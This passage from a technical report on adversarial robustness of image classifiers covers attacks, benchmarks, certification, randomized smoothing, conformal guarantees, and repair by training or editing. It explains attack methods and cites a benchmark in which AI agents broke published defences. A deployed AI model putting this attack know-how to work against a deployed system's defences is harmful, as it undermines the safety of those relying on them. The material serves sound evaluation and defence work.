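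In *TARO* (2026), two standard diffusion purifiers scored 0.0% under an attack called DiffBreak. DiffBreak makes smooth changes over large areas and limits them by how similar the images look, not by ε, so its result applies to a different perturbation set and does not replace the 45.83%.

*Keep It Real* (2025) tested several purifiers that compress and then restore an image, and not all of them collapsed. One did well against attacks that used its gradients but collapsed under black-box attacks and substitute gradients, a clear case of masking. Two others, built to restore realistic detail, lost only a little accuracy. For one of these two, the true gradients gave the best or nearly the best attack, as expected without masking. At ε = 16/255, a substitute gradient sometimes worked better, so this purifier may still have some masking.

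Designing an adaptive attack used to take an expert, but language models can now do some of this work. Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of published defences, and 24 simplified versions written for teaching. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the teaching versions and 37% of the real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone broke 13% of the real defences, and the later Claude Opus 4 broke 30%. Newer models will probably do better. A company could run such an agent on its own defence before relying on it, though a failed attack would be only weak evidence that the defence is robust. Carlini and colleagues caution that an attack that succeeds in their benchmark may not defeat the same defence with better settings.

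### The best results on standard benchmarks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests every network with AutoAttack and also records the network's lowest accuracy under any known attack. According to the paper *RobustBench*, the maintainers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack appears to overestimate robustness.

In early April 2026, the best network for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 had an accuracy of 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images. A well-known network from 2018, trained on PGD attacks, stands at 44.04%. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best result at the same ε was 42.66%. These entries show how much the attack can matter:

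| Network (ℓ∞, ε = 8/255) | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse is a component added to a trained network to suppress small variations inside it. Under AutoAttack, it seems to add about two points to each of the two networks' scores. Under APGD with a substitute gradient for the new component, both networks do slightly worse than they did without it. The neural ODE entry lost seven points under a transfer attack from the network it was built on.

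The ImageNet figures are less certain. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses RobustBench's AutoAttack column, where the best ImageNet network reaches 62.12% at ε = 4/255. The same column lists 75.28% as the best CIFAR-10 result, so the ImageNet figure may also fall under an adaptive attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter network, which would be a better result if measured at the same ε.

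### The gap between attacks and proofs

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, 73.71% is 38.22 percentage points above the certified accuracy of 35.49% that α,β-CROWN reached on the better of Kaulen's two networks for that ε. The two figures come from different networks, so the gap has several causes.

Loose proofs explain very little of it, since even a perfect verifier could not have raised the figure for Kaulen's network above 36.83%. RobustBench lists another network trained for verification, with 32.64% accuracy under attack and 32.24% proven, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points.

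The remaining 36.88 points are the gap between the leading network's score and the highest score Kaulen's network could achieve. Part of this gap may reflect vulnerabilities in the leading network that no attack has found yet. The rest would be a real advantage, since training a network to be easy to verify makes it less accurate. Kaulen's network classifies only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, so its score could not come near the leading network's 73.71%, whether measured by attack or by proof.

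Nobody knows how the 36.88 points divide, but results from later attacks give some indication. On the leading CIFAR-100 network, a newer attack lowered the result by only 0.01 points. The largest corrections in the table, 7 and 11 points, are for unusual designs that AutoAttack handles poorly. The leading CIFAR-10 network would be no more robust than Kaulen's only if AutoAttack had missed counterexamples on more than a third of all test images. That seems unlikely for an ordinary network trained on attacks, though SoundnessBench shows that attacks can miss failures.

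The attacks show that the leading network's robust accuracy on these test images, at this ε, is at most 73.71%. Better attacks can only lower this figure, as they lowered DiffPure's within two years. A test report should therefore name the attacks, the number of steps and restarts, and the date, so that readers can tell whether a stronger attack has appeared since.

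## Statistical guarantees as a middle course

If the verifier reaches no verdict on an image and every attack fails, statistical methods can still provide guarantees about robustness. They run the network on many random inputs and calculate what the results imply about untested inputs. These guarantees are easy to confuse with each other and with a proof. Some cover every input in the perturbation set, others cover only most of them, and some apply to a modified classifier instead of the original network.

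### Random sampling

The simplest method draws random inputs from the perturbation set and counts the failures. If a share q of the set fails, the probability that n independent samples include no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. For n = 10,000 and q = 0.03%, this is about 5%. Seeing no failures in 10,000 samples therefore gives 95% confidence that less than about 0.03% of the set fails. This upper bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of one in a billion requires three billion samples without a failure.

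This is a Clopper–Pearson bound, which requires no knowledge of the network's design. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) gives it as an example of an interval that is valid whatever the true failure rate.

At ε = 0.6, the example network fails on about 9% of its square, and 50 samples will include a failure with 99% probability. At ε = 0.5001, it fails on only 0.01% of the square, and 10,000 samples will include no failures 37% of the time.

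With many inputs, the failing share can be tiny even when the network is very fragile. Consider a margin with 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1:

f = 50 − (x1 + x2 + … + x100).

The original input is all zeros, where the margin is 50. The network fails if the sum reaches 50, but in a random sample the positive and negative values mostly cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sum of n independent values between −1 and 1, each with mean zero, reaches t with probability at most exp(−t²/2n). With t = 50 and n = 100, this bound is exp(−12.5), or less than 4 in a million, so 10,000 samples have less than a 4% chance of including a failure.

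A gradient attack finds one in a single step. The margin falls at the same rate in every coordinate, so a gradient-sign step of size 1 sets all 100 inputs to 1 and lowers the margin to −50.

Sampling is therefore unsuitable for judging resistance to an attacker. It is reasonable for random disturbances such as sensor noise, as long as the samples follow the same distribution as the real noise. Even then, a 0.03% failure rate may be too high, because it would allow a camera that takes 30 images a second to fail about every two minutes.

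### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also relies on random noise, but its guarantee covers every input within a certain distance of the original, including those an attacker would choose. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gets this guarantee by replacing any network, called the base classifier, with a smoothed classifier built from it. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to each coordinate of the input.

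An engineer certifies an image as follows:

1. Run the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies and note the most frequent class.
2. Run it on a large fresh batch and count how often that class comes up. Reusing the first batch would bias the count in favour of the class it selected.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of that class, at a chosen confidence such as 99.9%.
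4. If p is above 1/2, certify the radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, issue no certificate.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5 and about 9,930 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same class, then p is about 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, and R is about 1.16 in Euclidean distance.

The formula works because moving the input by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies with it, and the new cloud overlaps with the old one. Cohen and colleagues worked out that the worst case is a base classifier with a straight boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. For that classifier, the probability of the top class falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 0.5 can lower the probability from 99% to no less than 91%. At a distance of 1.16 it can reach 50%, and beyond that the majority may change. The argument holds for networks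 of any size or design.

The nearest failure for the 100-input margin has every coordinate at 0.5 and lies at a Euclidean distance of 5. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves a linear classifier's answers unchanged and that the formula then gives exactly this distance. The attack found a failure at distance 10, which is too far away for any valid certificate to cover. In practice, the number of samples also limits the radius. With σ = 0.5, virtually all noisy copies get the correct class, but 10,000 unanimous copies support a radius of only 1.6 at 99.9% confidence, and 100,000 support 1.9. A radius close to 5 requires more noise.

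When every pixel can change, a Euclidean radius covers only small changes to each one, and this limit shrinks as images get larger. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixels from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 includes every change of up to 5/255 per pixel. The same radius doesn't cover a change of 1/255 to every pixel of a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. Suppose the base classifier, the two-input example network, gave a wrong answer at the single point (0.1, 0). Random noise would practically never hit that point, so p and R would stay the same and the smoothed classifier would still answer correctly there. A company that certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base classifier to save computing time therefore has no guarantee.

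### What smoothing costs

More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. On the example network at (0, 0), where the nearest failure is at distance 0.5, σ = 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.49 and σ = 1 gives only 0.12. At σ = 2, the base classifier mislabels about 60% of the noisy copies, so the smoothed classifier misclassifies (0, 0) even though the base classifier gets it right.

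Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The base classifier also has to be accurate on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for an older smoothing method that uses uniform noise and measures distance by the sum of the changes. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, the older method's certified accuracy was 69.8% when the classifier was trained on noisy images and 10.2%, about the same as guessing, when it was not.

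An engineer can put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier instead of training the classifier on noisy images. Diffusion denoisers lost much of their claimed robustness when researchers attacked them as stand-alone purifiers. In smoothing, however, the denoiser is part of the base classifier, so the certificate covers it however well it works, though its errors still reduce accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trained the classifier on difficult cases in which the denoiser misjudges the noise. For handwritten digits at a radius of 1.25, this raised certified accuracy from 89.8% to 92.0%.

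No single noise level σ suits both small and large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore chooses σ separately for each image. The guarantee holds only if σ stays the same throughout the certified region, so the method also smooths and certifies the component that chooses σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the total error probability is the sum of the two. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1.0 was 15% to 20% higher in relative terms than with earlier methods that vary the noise. The method needs about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

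The computation needed at run time is often the bigger obstacle. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing method without randomness, reports that certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs. A prediction without a certificate takes fewer runs, but Sun and colleagues still count 100.

*LipNeXt* also objects that a small share of certificates, typically less than 0.1%, may be false, which it considers unacceptable where security is critical. At 0.1%, the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 images is at most ten. However, if all the noisy copies agree, lowering the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius only doubles the number of samples.

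Two methods from 2026 reduce the computation needed. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network, which makes certification almost ten times as fast. Park (2026), in *RRISE*, trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, so that one run replaces up to 10,000. Its certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing, and after about 100,000 images it had saved as much computation as preparing the training data had required.

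Park corrects the predicted radii with a single calibration on sample images. Such calibration usually gives only what *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over inputs rather than for each one. The errors could then be concentrated in one kind of image, so a company should check whether its certificates apply to individual images before quoting them for a particular image.

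### Conformal methods

Conformal methods keep the original network but do not cover every input. They estimate a set that contains nearly all of the network's outputs, then check whether that set includes any failures. NNV and its Python successor n2v offer this as an alternative when exact analysis would take too long or run out of memory.

NNV's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* describes a version in which the user first chooses a probability distribution over the perturbation set, such as one that makes all allowed changes equally likely. The tool trains a small surrogate network to imitate the original and calculates the set of all outputs the surrogate can produce. It then runs both networks on fresh random inputs, the calibration set, and for each input records the largest difference between their outputs. It enlarges the surrogate's output set by the second-largest of these recorded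 differences.

With 8,000 calibration inputs, the tool can provide 99.9% coverage at 99.7% confidence. Coverage is the probability that a new random input gives an output inside the enlarged set. It can fall below 99.9% only if at most one of the 8,000 inputs was among the 0.1% with the largest disagreements. On average there would be eight, and the chance of one or fewer is about 0.3%.

Coverage depends on the chosen distribution, and an attacker does not draw inputs from it. For the 100-input margin, a simple version without a surrogate would find margins between roughly 29 and 71 in its random samples and classify the network as safe, although the margin in the worst corner is −50. A well-trained linear surrogate would avoid this mistake because it would reproduce the formula, which gives margins from −50 to 150. A surrogate can therefore reveal failures that sampling misses, but the statistical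 guarantee doesn't ensure that it will.

Surrogates don't work for every problem. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) studies segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, including one that produces more than eight million scores per image. When the whole image could change, analyzing the surrogate took too long or ran out of memory. The researchers replaced it with a "clipping block", which moves each output to the nearest point in a region spanned by outputs from random samples. This scales better, but on the 100-input margin it would again miss the worst corner.

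Their running times are short for networks of this size. All runs had a stated confidence of 99.7%, and the last one used the simple version:

| Images | Parameters | Calibration inputs | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 minutes |
| Retinal scans | 5.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 minutes |
| Road scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 minutes |
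| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 921 | 99% | 3.5 minutes |

In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tried the surrogate method on TinyYOLO, a small object detector, with ε = 1/255. They picked three of the benchmark's 72 questions at random and used 9,230 calibration inputs for each, just enough for 99.9% coverage at 99.9% confidence. All three returned "UNSAT" in 111 to 132 seconds. This shows that the method runs on such a network, but three questions are too few to judge reliably how often it succeeds.

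NNV returns "UNSAT" both for a proof and for a probabilistic guarantee, so anyone relying on the verdict needs to know which mode and settings produced it. Tumlin and colleagues state that in the probabilistic mode, the set may leave out some outputs. According to NNV's *Conformal Prediction Setup*, coverage and confidence both default to 99%, which allows up to 1% of random inputs to produce outputs outside the set. Ladner and colleagues list conformal methods among the techniques of both NNV and n2v, so some of the questions counted as proven for these tools at the 2026 competition may have only a probabilistic guarantee.

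Plain counting gives a tighter bound on how often a random change alters the answer. With 9,230 samples and no failures, the Clopper–Pearson bound puts the failure rate below 0.075% at 99.9% confidence, whereas the conformal method only puts it below 0.1%. The conformal method is more useful when an engineer needs the set of outputs itself, for example to pass it to another stage of the analysis.

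Coppola and Mazo criticise several papers on control systems for treating conformal coverage as if it directly measured the failure rate. A prediction set that contains every possible outcome always counts as correct, so a method can reach its stated success rate partly by returning useless sets. They recommend binomial bounds such as Clopper–Pearson for estimating failure rates. They also point out that users must choose the coverage level before they look at the calibration results.

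### What a safety argument can claim

The table gives the strongest claim that each method supports for one image, using the settings from the examples above:

| Method | Classifier | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | original | No change in the perturbation set alters the answer. |
| Randomized smoothing | smoothed | With 99.9% confidence, no change smaller than R alters the answer. |
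| Conformal method | original | With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of random changes give an output in a set without failures. |
| Random sampling | original | With 95% confidence, less than 0.03% of random changes alter the answer. |
| Failed attacks | original | The attacks that were tried found no failure. |

Only exact verification and smoothing support a claim about an attacker who can choose any change within the limit, so smoothing is the only statistical substitute for a proof when the verifier leaves an image unresolved. To use it, the company must be willing to deploy the smoothed classifier and accept its lower accuracy. The engineer would also have to certify the whole test set again, because the earlier proofs apply only to the base classifier.

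Sampling and conformal results belong in the part of a safety argument that deals with random disturbances, along with the distribution used and the reasons to believe it matches real conditions. They should not count towards certified accuracy, because the 100-input margin would pass both a sampling test and the simple conformal test even though one gradient step would find a counterexample.

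## Repair by retraining or by adding defences

Once a verifier or an attack has produced a counterexample, the engineer has to change the network or the system around it. Khedher and colleagues sort the possible changes into three families and give an example of each:

- changing the input data, for example by adding noisy copies of the training inputs;
- changing the classifier, for example by masking its gradients;
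- adding an external model, for example a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce inputs that fool another network.

The list was out of date when it appeared. Researchers had published strong evidence against the first two examples years earlier, and Khedher and colleagues' description of the third is ambiguous. Adversarial training, which has held up much better, appears in their rules for moving between stages but has no entry of its own in the list.

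Adding noisy copies of the training data, or Gaussian data augmentation, teaches a network to ignore random noise, but random noise rarely resembles the changes an attacker would choose. For the 100-input margin from the previous section, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per input causes a failure only if the sum is ten standard deviations above its average. Training would practically never include such a case, but an attacker can create one by raising every input by 0.5. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) tested the defence that Khedher and colleagues cite, which combines noisy copies with a ReLU whose output has an upper limit. Existing attacks defeated it with 100% success. Noisy training data is still useful for randomized smoothing.

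Khedher and colleagues' GAN example mixes two ideas. One is adversarial training with a learned attack, in which a generator produces adversarial changes while the main network learns to resist them. The other is the use of external models that run alongside the deployed network. Purifiers and detectors work this way, and they need a different kind of test.

### Repairs that only hide the failures

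Gradient masking is the most harmful of the three recommendations, because it can let a network pass the attack stage while every failure remains. If a developer tried to repair the example network at ε = 0.6 with the rounding step from the section on attacks, the pipeline would only record an unresolved input for which PGD found no adversarial example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), a study of such defences, appeared six years before the pipeline paper.

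*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can mask gradients: by including a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding; by using randomness; or by running a network repeatedly on its own output.

Compressing a network after repairing it can also cause masking. Heavy quantisation, which stores numbers with very few bits, rounds values inside the network. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that this rounding can make a network look resistant to gradient attacks, and that attackers can get around it by running the attack on the full-precision version.

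The simplest check is to rerun the old counterexamples. The rounded network fails at (0.6, 0), as the original did. A real repair must pass this test, but a bad repair that has only moved the failures slightly can also pass it.

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) gives particular weight to one of the warning signs listed earlier, black-box attacks that succeed where white-box attacks fail. The opposite result counts against masking but does not rule it out. In *Fluently Lying* (2026), white-box attacks had a large effect on an object detector, while attacks transferred from other models had almost none. The tests did not include other black-box attacks or the full AutoAttack suite.

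An engineer can also compare the gradient with the slope measured by moving the input slightly in both directions, as ZOO does. At (0.3, 0.1), the gradient of the rounded example network is zero. Moving x1 by 0.01 each way changes the margin from 0.42 to 0.38, a slope of −2, which exposes the masking. Moving it by 0.001 changes nothing, because both values round back to 0.3, so it is important to try several step sizes. *DRIFT* (2025) ran this check with three step sizes on a defended image classifier. The gradients had a typical length of 1.67, and in 95% of cases the slope predicted from the gradient was within 0.05 of the measured slope.

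Another option is to replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* did this for the purifier that masked its gradients. The attack performed about as well as before, so the original gradient had given it little useful information.

Passing such checks does not rule out gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to the common practice of assuming that a network is free of masking if it shows none of five warning signs. Some masked networks, especially those with random defences, show none of them.

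### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts attacks inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training inputs. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst version of each input:

minimise over the weights θ: average over (x, y) of [ max of L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ in the perturbation set of x ].

Here y is the correct class and L is the loss, usually cross-entropy. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD estimates it. The training loop has four steps:

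1. Take a batch of training inputs.
2. Attack each one with PGD, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the resulting adversarial examples.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then return to step 1.

The attack has to start from scratch each time because the weights have changed. Old adversarial examples may no longer fool the network, and new ones may have appeared.

The example network can be repaired this way if both units share an adjustable weight w, which starts at 1:

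f = 1 − w·ReLU(x1 + x2) − w·ReLU(x1 − x2).

At ε = 0.6, the worst margin around (0, 0) is 1 − 1.2w, which is −0.2 at the starting value w = 1. PGD finds it at (0.6, 0.6). With two classes, cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), and at this point it rises by 0.66 per unit of w. A weight update with step size 0.3 therefore lowers w to about 0.8, which raises the worst margin to 0.04 and repairs the network at this input. If PGD had stalled in the left triangle, the gradient would have been zero for the weights as well as the input, so that round would not have changed the network.

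Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten attack steps takes about 11 times as much as ordinary training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* adds that the network may also need to be much larger, which increases the computation further.

Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, by an amount that depends on the task and on ε. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained the same seven-layer design with many different methods:

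| Images and ε | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% |

The protection may not extend to changes outside the training set-up. With w = 0.8, the example network withstands ε = 0.6 but fails at ε = 0.63. Mao and colleagues tested their digit networks on 15 kinds of corruption absent from their training. Robust training helped a lot against some and did serious harm against others. Adversarial training worked better against added stripes, and certified training worked better when only the outlines of the digits remained, but both failed when the brightness changed. An engineer who retrains a network against small pixel changes should therefore test it again on the disturbances expected in use, because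 retraining may have made it worse at handling them.

### Certified training

Adversarially trained networks are hard to verify, partly because many of their neurons can switch between active and inactive within the perturbation set. Certified training leaves fewer such neurons and makes proofs easier. On digits at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues found about a third as many switching neurons after training with interval bounds as after EDAC, an improved form of adversarial training. They estimated these numbers by running each network on 50 noisy copies of an input.

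Certified training replaces the attack with a bound. In its simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), the program computes a lower bound on every margin and then calculates the loss as if the network had reached all of these bounds. Since lower margins mean a higher loss,

loss under attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from bounds.

The program usually starts with ε = 0 and increases it gradually, which keeps training stable. An update takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, far less than a ten-step attack.

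The drawback is that the loss also penalises the looseness of the bounds. For the example network at ε = 0.6, the interval bound is 1 − 2.4w. Suppose that the training data also contains the input (1, 0), which belongs to the other class, so f should be negative there:

| w | True worst margin around (0, 0) | Interval bound | Answer at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | −1.4 | correct |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | −0.92 | correct |
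| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.04 | wrong |

At w = 0.8, the network is robust around (0, 0) and classifies (1, 0) correctly, but interval analysis cannot prove the robustness. An interval proof requires training to push w below 0.42, and the network then misclassifies (1, 0). This is over-regularisation, in which training restricts the weights more than the task requires. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, interval training reduced ordinary accuracy from 91.27% to 67.49%.

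Tighter bounds would help in the example, but in real networks they also make the loss harder to minimise. In the example, the linear relaxation gives 1 − 1.8w, so a weight of 0.55 would allow a proof and still classify (1, 0) correctly. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP, which adds a linear relaxation to the intervals, certified 1.1 percentage points more images than plain IBP at 2/255 but 2.7 points fewer at 8/255.

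Mixing the two losses has worked better. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, introduced MTL-IBP, which uses a single coefficient α between 0 and 1:

L = (1 − α)·L(attack) + α·L(bounds).

Training with the mixed loss is adversarial training when α = 0 and interval training when α = 1. For the example at w = 0.8, the attack loss is 0.67 and the bound loss is 1.26. The mixed loss is 0.96 for α = 0.5 and 0.68 for α = 0.01, where training is almost purely adversarial. A stronger verifier can work with looser interval bounds, which allows a smaller α that preserves more ordinary accuracy.

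The mixed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. This does not affect the soundness of the certificates, which come from the verifier that checks the finished network. De Palma and colleagues also found that a mixed loss closer to the true worst case did not necessarily produce a better network, so developers have to find α by experiment.

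At ε = 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 78.82% ordinary accuracy and 64.41% certified accuracy, compared with 67.49% and 55.99% for interval training. At ε = 8/255, it gained almost 6 points of ordinary accuracy but only 0.13 points of certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues found that newer methods lose much of their claimed advantage at large ε when researchers tune plain interval training just as carefully.

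Switching to another certified training method may not help with inputs that remain uncertified. Mao and colleagues trained digit classifiers with six such methods at ε = 0.3 and tried to certify each network on the same 10,000 images. On 452 images, they could certify none of the six. Even one such image would have been unlikely if the methods failed independently, so some images seem to be hard for all of them.

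### Learning from an adversarially trained network

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, published a method called AD-CERT in June 2026. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In AD-CERT, the teacher is an adversarially trained network of the same design, and its weights stay fixed. For each training image, the program attacks the student and compares the student's class probabilities on the altered image with the teacher's on the original. It combines this comparison with the interval loss:

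L = (1 − α)·KL(teacher on x, student on x′) + α·L(bounds).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The method differs from MTL-IBP by replacing the correct label in the attack loss with the teacher's probabilities, which gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 80% to "stop" and 10% to "speed limit", the target margin between them is ln 8, or about 2.1. With the label alone, cross-entropy would keep falling as the margin grew, without limit. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother.

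On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 2/255, AD-CERT reached 79.21% ordinary accuracy and 65.08% certified accuracy. With a limit of 8/255 it reached 53.69% and 35.84%, and on TinyImageNet with a limit of 1/255 it reached 40.06% and 28.19%. Averaged over these three tests, its certified accuracy was 0.37 percentage points above the best earlier result for a ReLU network in the paper's comparison.

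That lead is too small to settle which method is best. The MTL-IBP figures come from Mao and colleagues, who used the verifier MN-BaB, while Melis and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, so part of the difference may come from the verifier. In a fairer comparison at 8/255, with three training runs for each method, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP 35.05%, but MTL-IBP's results varied by about 0.9 points. Konstantin Kaulen's standard network for 2/255, described in Ladner and colleagues' competition report, also beat AD-CERT on ordinary and certified accuracy.

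Melis and colleagues also report that AD-CERT leads CC-DIST, an earlier distillation method, by up to 5.4 points. For that comparison they trained CC-DIST themselves and certified 59.80% of the images, whereas its developer had reported 64.60%. They attribute this gap mainly to using a different teacher. Against the developer's figure, AD-CERT's lead is about half a point.

One of their side experiments suggests that a copy of a repaired network may not be robust if it is trained only to match the original on unaltered images. At 8/255, they trained a student to match a robust teacher in this way, without any interval loss. The student's ordinary accuracy was 81.32%, higher than the teacher's, but its accuracy under attack was 0.52%, compared with the teacher's 42.48%. When the student also had to match the teacher's answers while under attack, its accuracy under attack was 41.64%.

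### Adversarial or certified training

For the clearest comparison, the table uses one network design, one dataset (CIFAR-10) and one ε (2/255). The AD-CERT figures are from 2026, and the others are from Mao and colleagues' 2025 benchmark. The last column gives the share of images, in percentage points, on which the network withstood the attacks but was not proved robust.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
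|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | about 72 |
| Interval bounds (IBP) | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |

Adversarial training gives about 9 points more ordinary accuracy than AD-CERT and 4 points more accuracy under attack, but hardly any proofs of robustness. The "about 0%" of images certified is a rough estimate, since Mao and colleagues tried only the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each, and certified none. If those ten are typical, the true share could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

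Trying to verify the whole test set would take 84 days if all 7,241 images that withstood the attacks ran for the full 1,000 seconds. Melis and colleagues trained their student network in seven hours, then needed about three days to certify it at 2/255 on part of one A100 graphics processor. Verification can still be slow after certified training, as up to 14% of images timed out on Kaulen's networks.

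Training for provable robustness lowers accuracy much more at 8/255. EDAC gives 78.95% ordinary accuracy and 42.48% under attack, while AD-CERT gives 53.69% and 36.69%. The certified network therefore misclassifies about 46 of every 100 unaltered images, which would rule it out for most applications despite its certificates. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, AD-CERT reaches 99.25% ordinary accuracy and 98.53% certified accuracy, so it provides proofs with almost no loss of accuracy.

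A company that needs proofs of robustness should use certified training if the task is easy enough, or ε small enough, to keep the accuracy loss acceptable. If attack tests are enough evidence, adversarial training usually gives a more accurate network.

### Purifiers and detectors

Purifiers and detectors leave the classifier unchanged. *MagNet* (2017) combines the two. Its detectors reject inputs that lie far from normal data, and its "reformer" moves the remaining inputs closer to normal data. Neither needs adversarial examples for training, so the defence does not depend on a particular attack.

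*MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* describes adversarial examples that defeat MagNet with only slightly larger changes to the input. In the same study, existing attacks defeated APE-GAN, a GAN-based purifier, with 100% success.

Because the classifier stays the same, earlier proofs about it remain valid, but they don't cover the whole system. The original example network is robust at (0, 0) for ε = 0.4. Suppose a purifier multiplies every input by 1.5 to increase contrast. It turns (0.4, 0) into (0.6, 0), where the margin is −0.2, so the combined system fails in the region where the classifier alone was proved robust.

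The perturbation set has to apply to the input of the whole system, before purification. An altered input x′ is a counterexample if

margin(purifier(x′)) ≤ 0 and the detector accepts x′.

Attacks should search for such inputs. An engineer can also combine the purifier, detector and classifier into one network and verify it, if the verifier supports all their operations. The test report should include the share of unaltered inputs that the detector rejects, because a detector that rejected every input would stop every attack.

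## Repair by editing the network and checking it again

Retraining can change every weight in a network to remove a few failures, and it needs training data that a company may have deleted or never received from its supplier. Training only on the failures avoids that problem, but the network may then forget what it learned earlier, an effect known as drawdown. The alternative is to look for a small edit to the finished network. This turns repair into an optimisation problem:

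minimise the size of the edit, subject to margin > 0 on every input that the specification covers.

The size of an edit to the network can be measured as the sum of the absolute weight changes (the ℓ1 norm) or the largest single change (the ℓ∞ norm). The specification may cover a list of individual inputs, every input in a region, or every pair of nearby inputs in a large part of the input space.

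### Repairing single points

At ε = 0.6, the example network fails at (0.6, 0) with a margin of −0.2. Suppose that an engineer may edit only the output weights of the two units, a and b, which both start at 1:

f = 1 − a·ReLU(x1 + x2) − b·ReLU(x1 − x2).

Both units output 0.6 at this point, so the margin is 1 − 0.6a − 0.6b. A margin of at least 0.04 requires a + b ≤ 1.6. Finding the smallest weight change under the ℓ1 norm that meets this constraint is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of weights. Any split of a total cut of 0.4 between the two weights is equally good, so a solver might return a = 0.6 and b = 1, which gives a margin of exactly 0.04.

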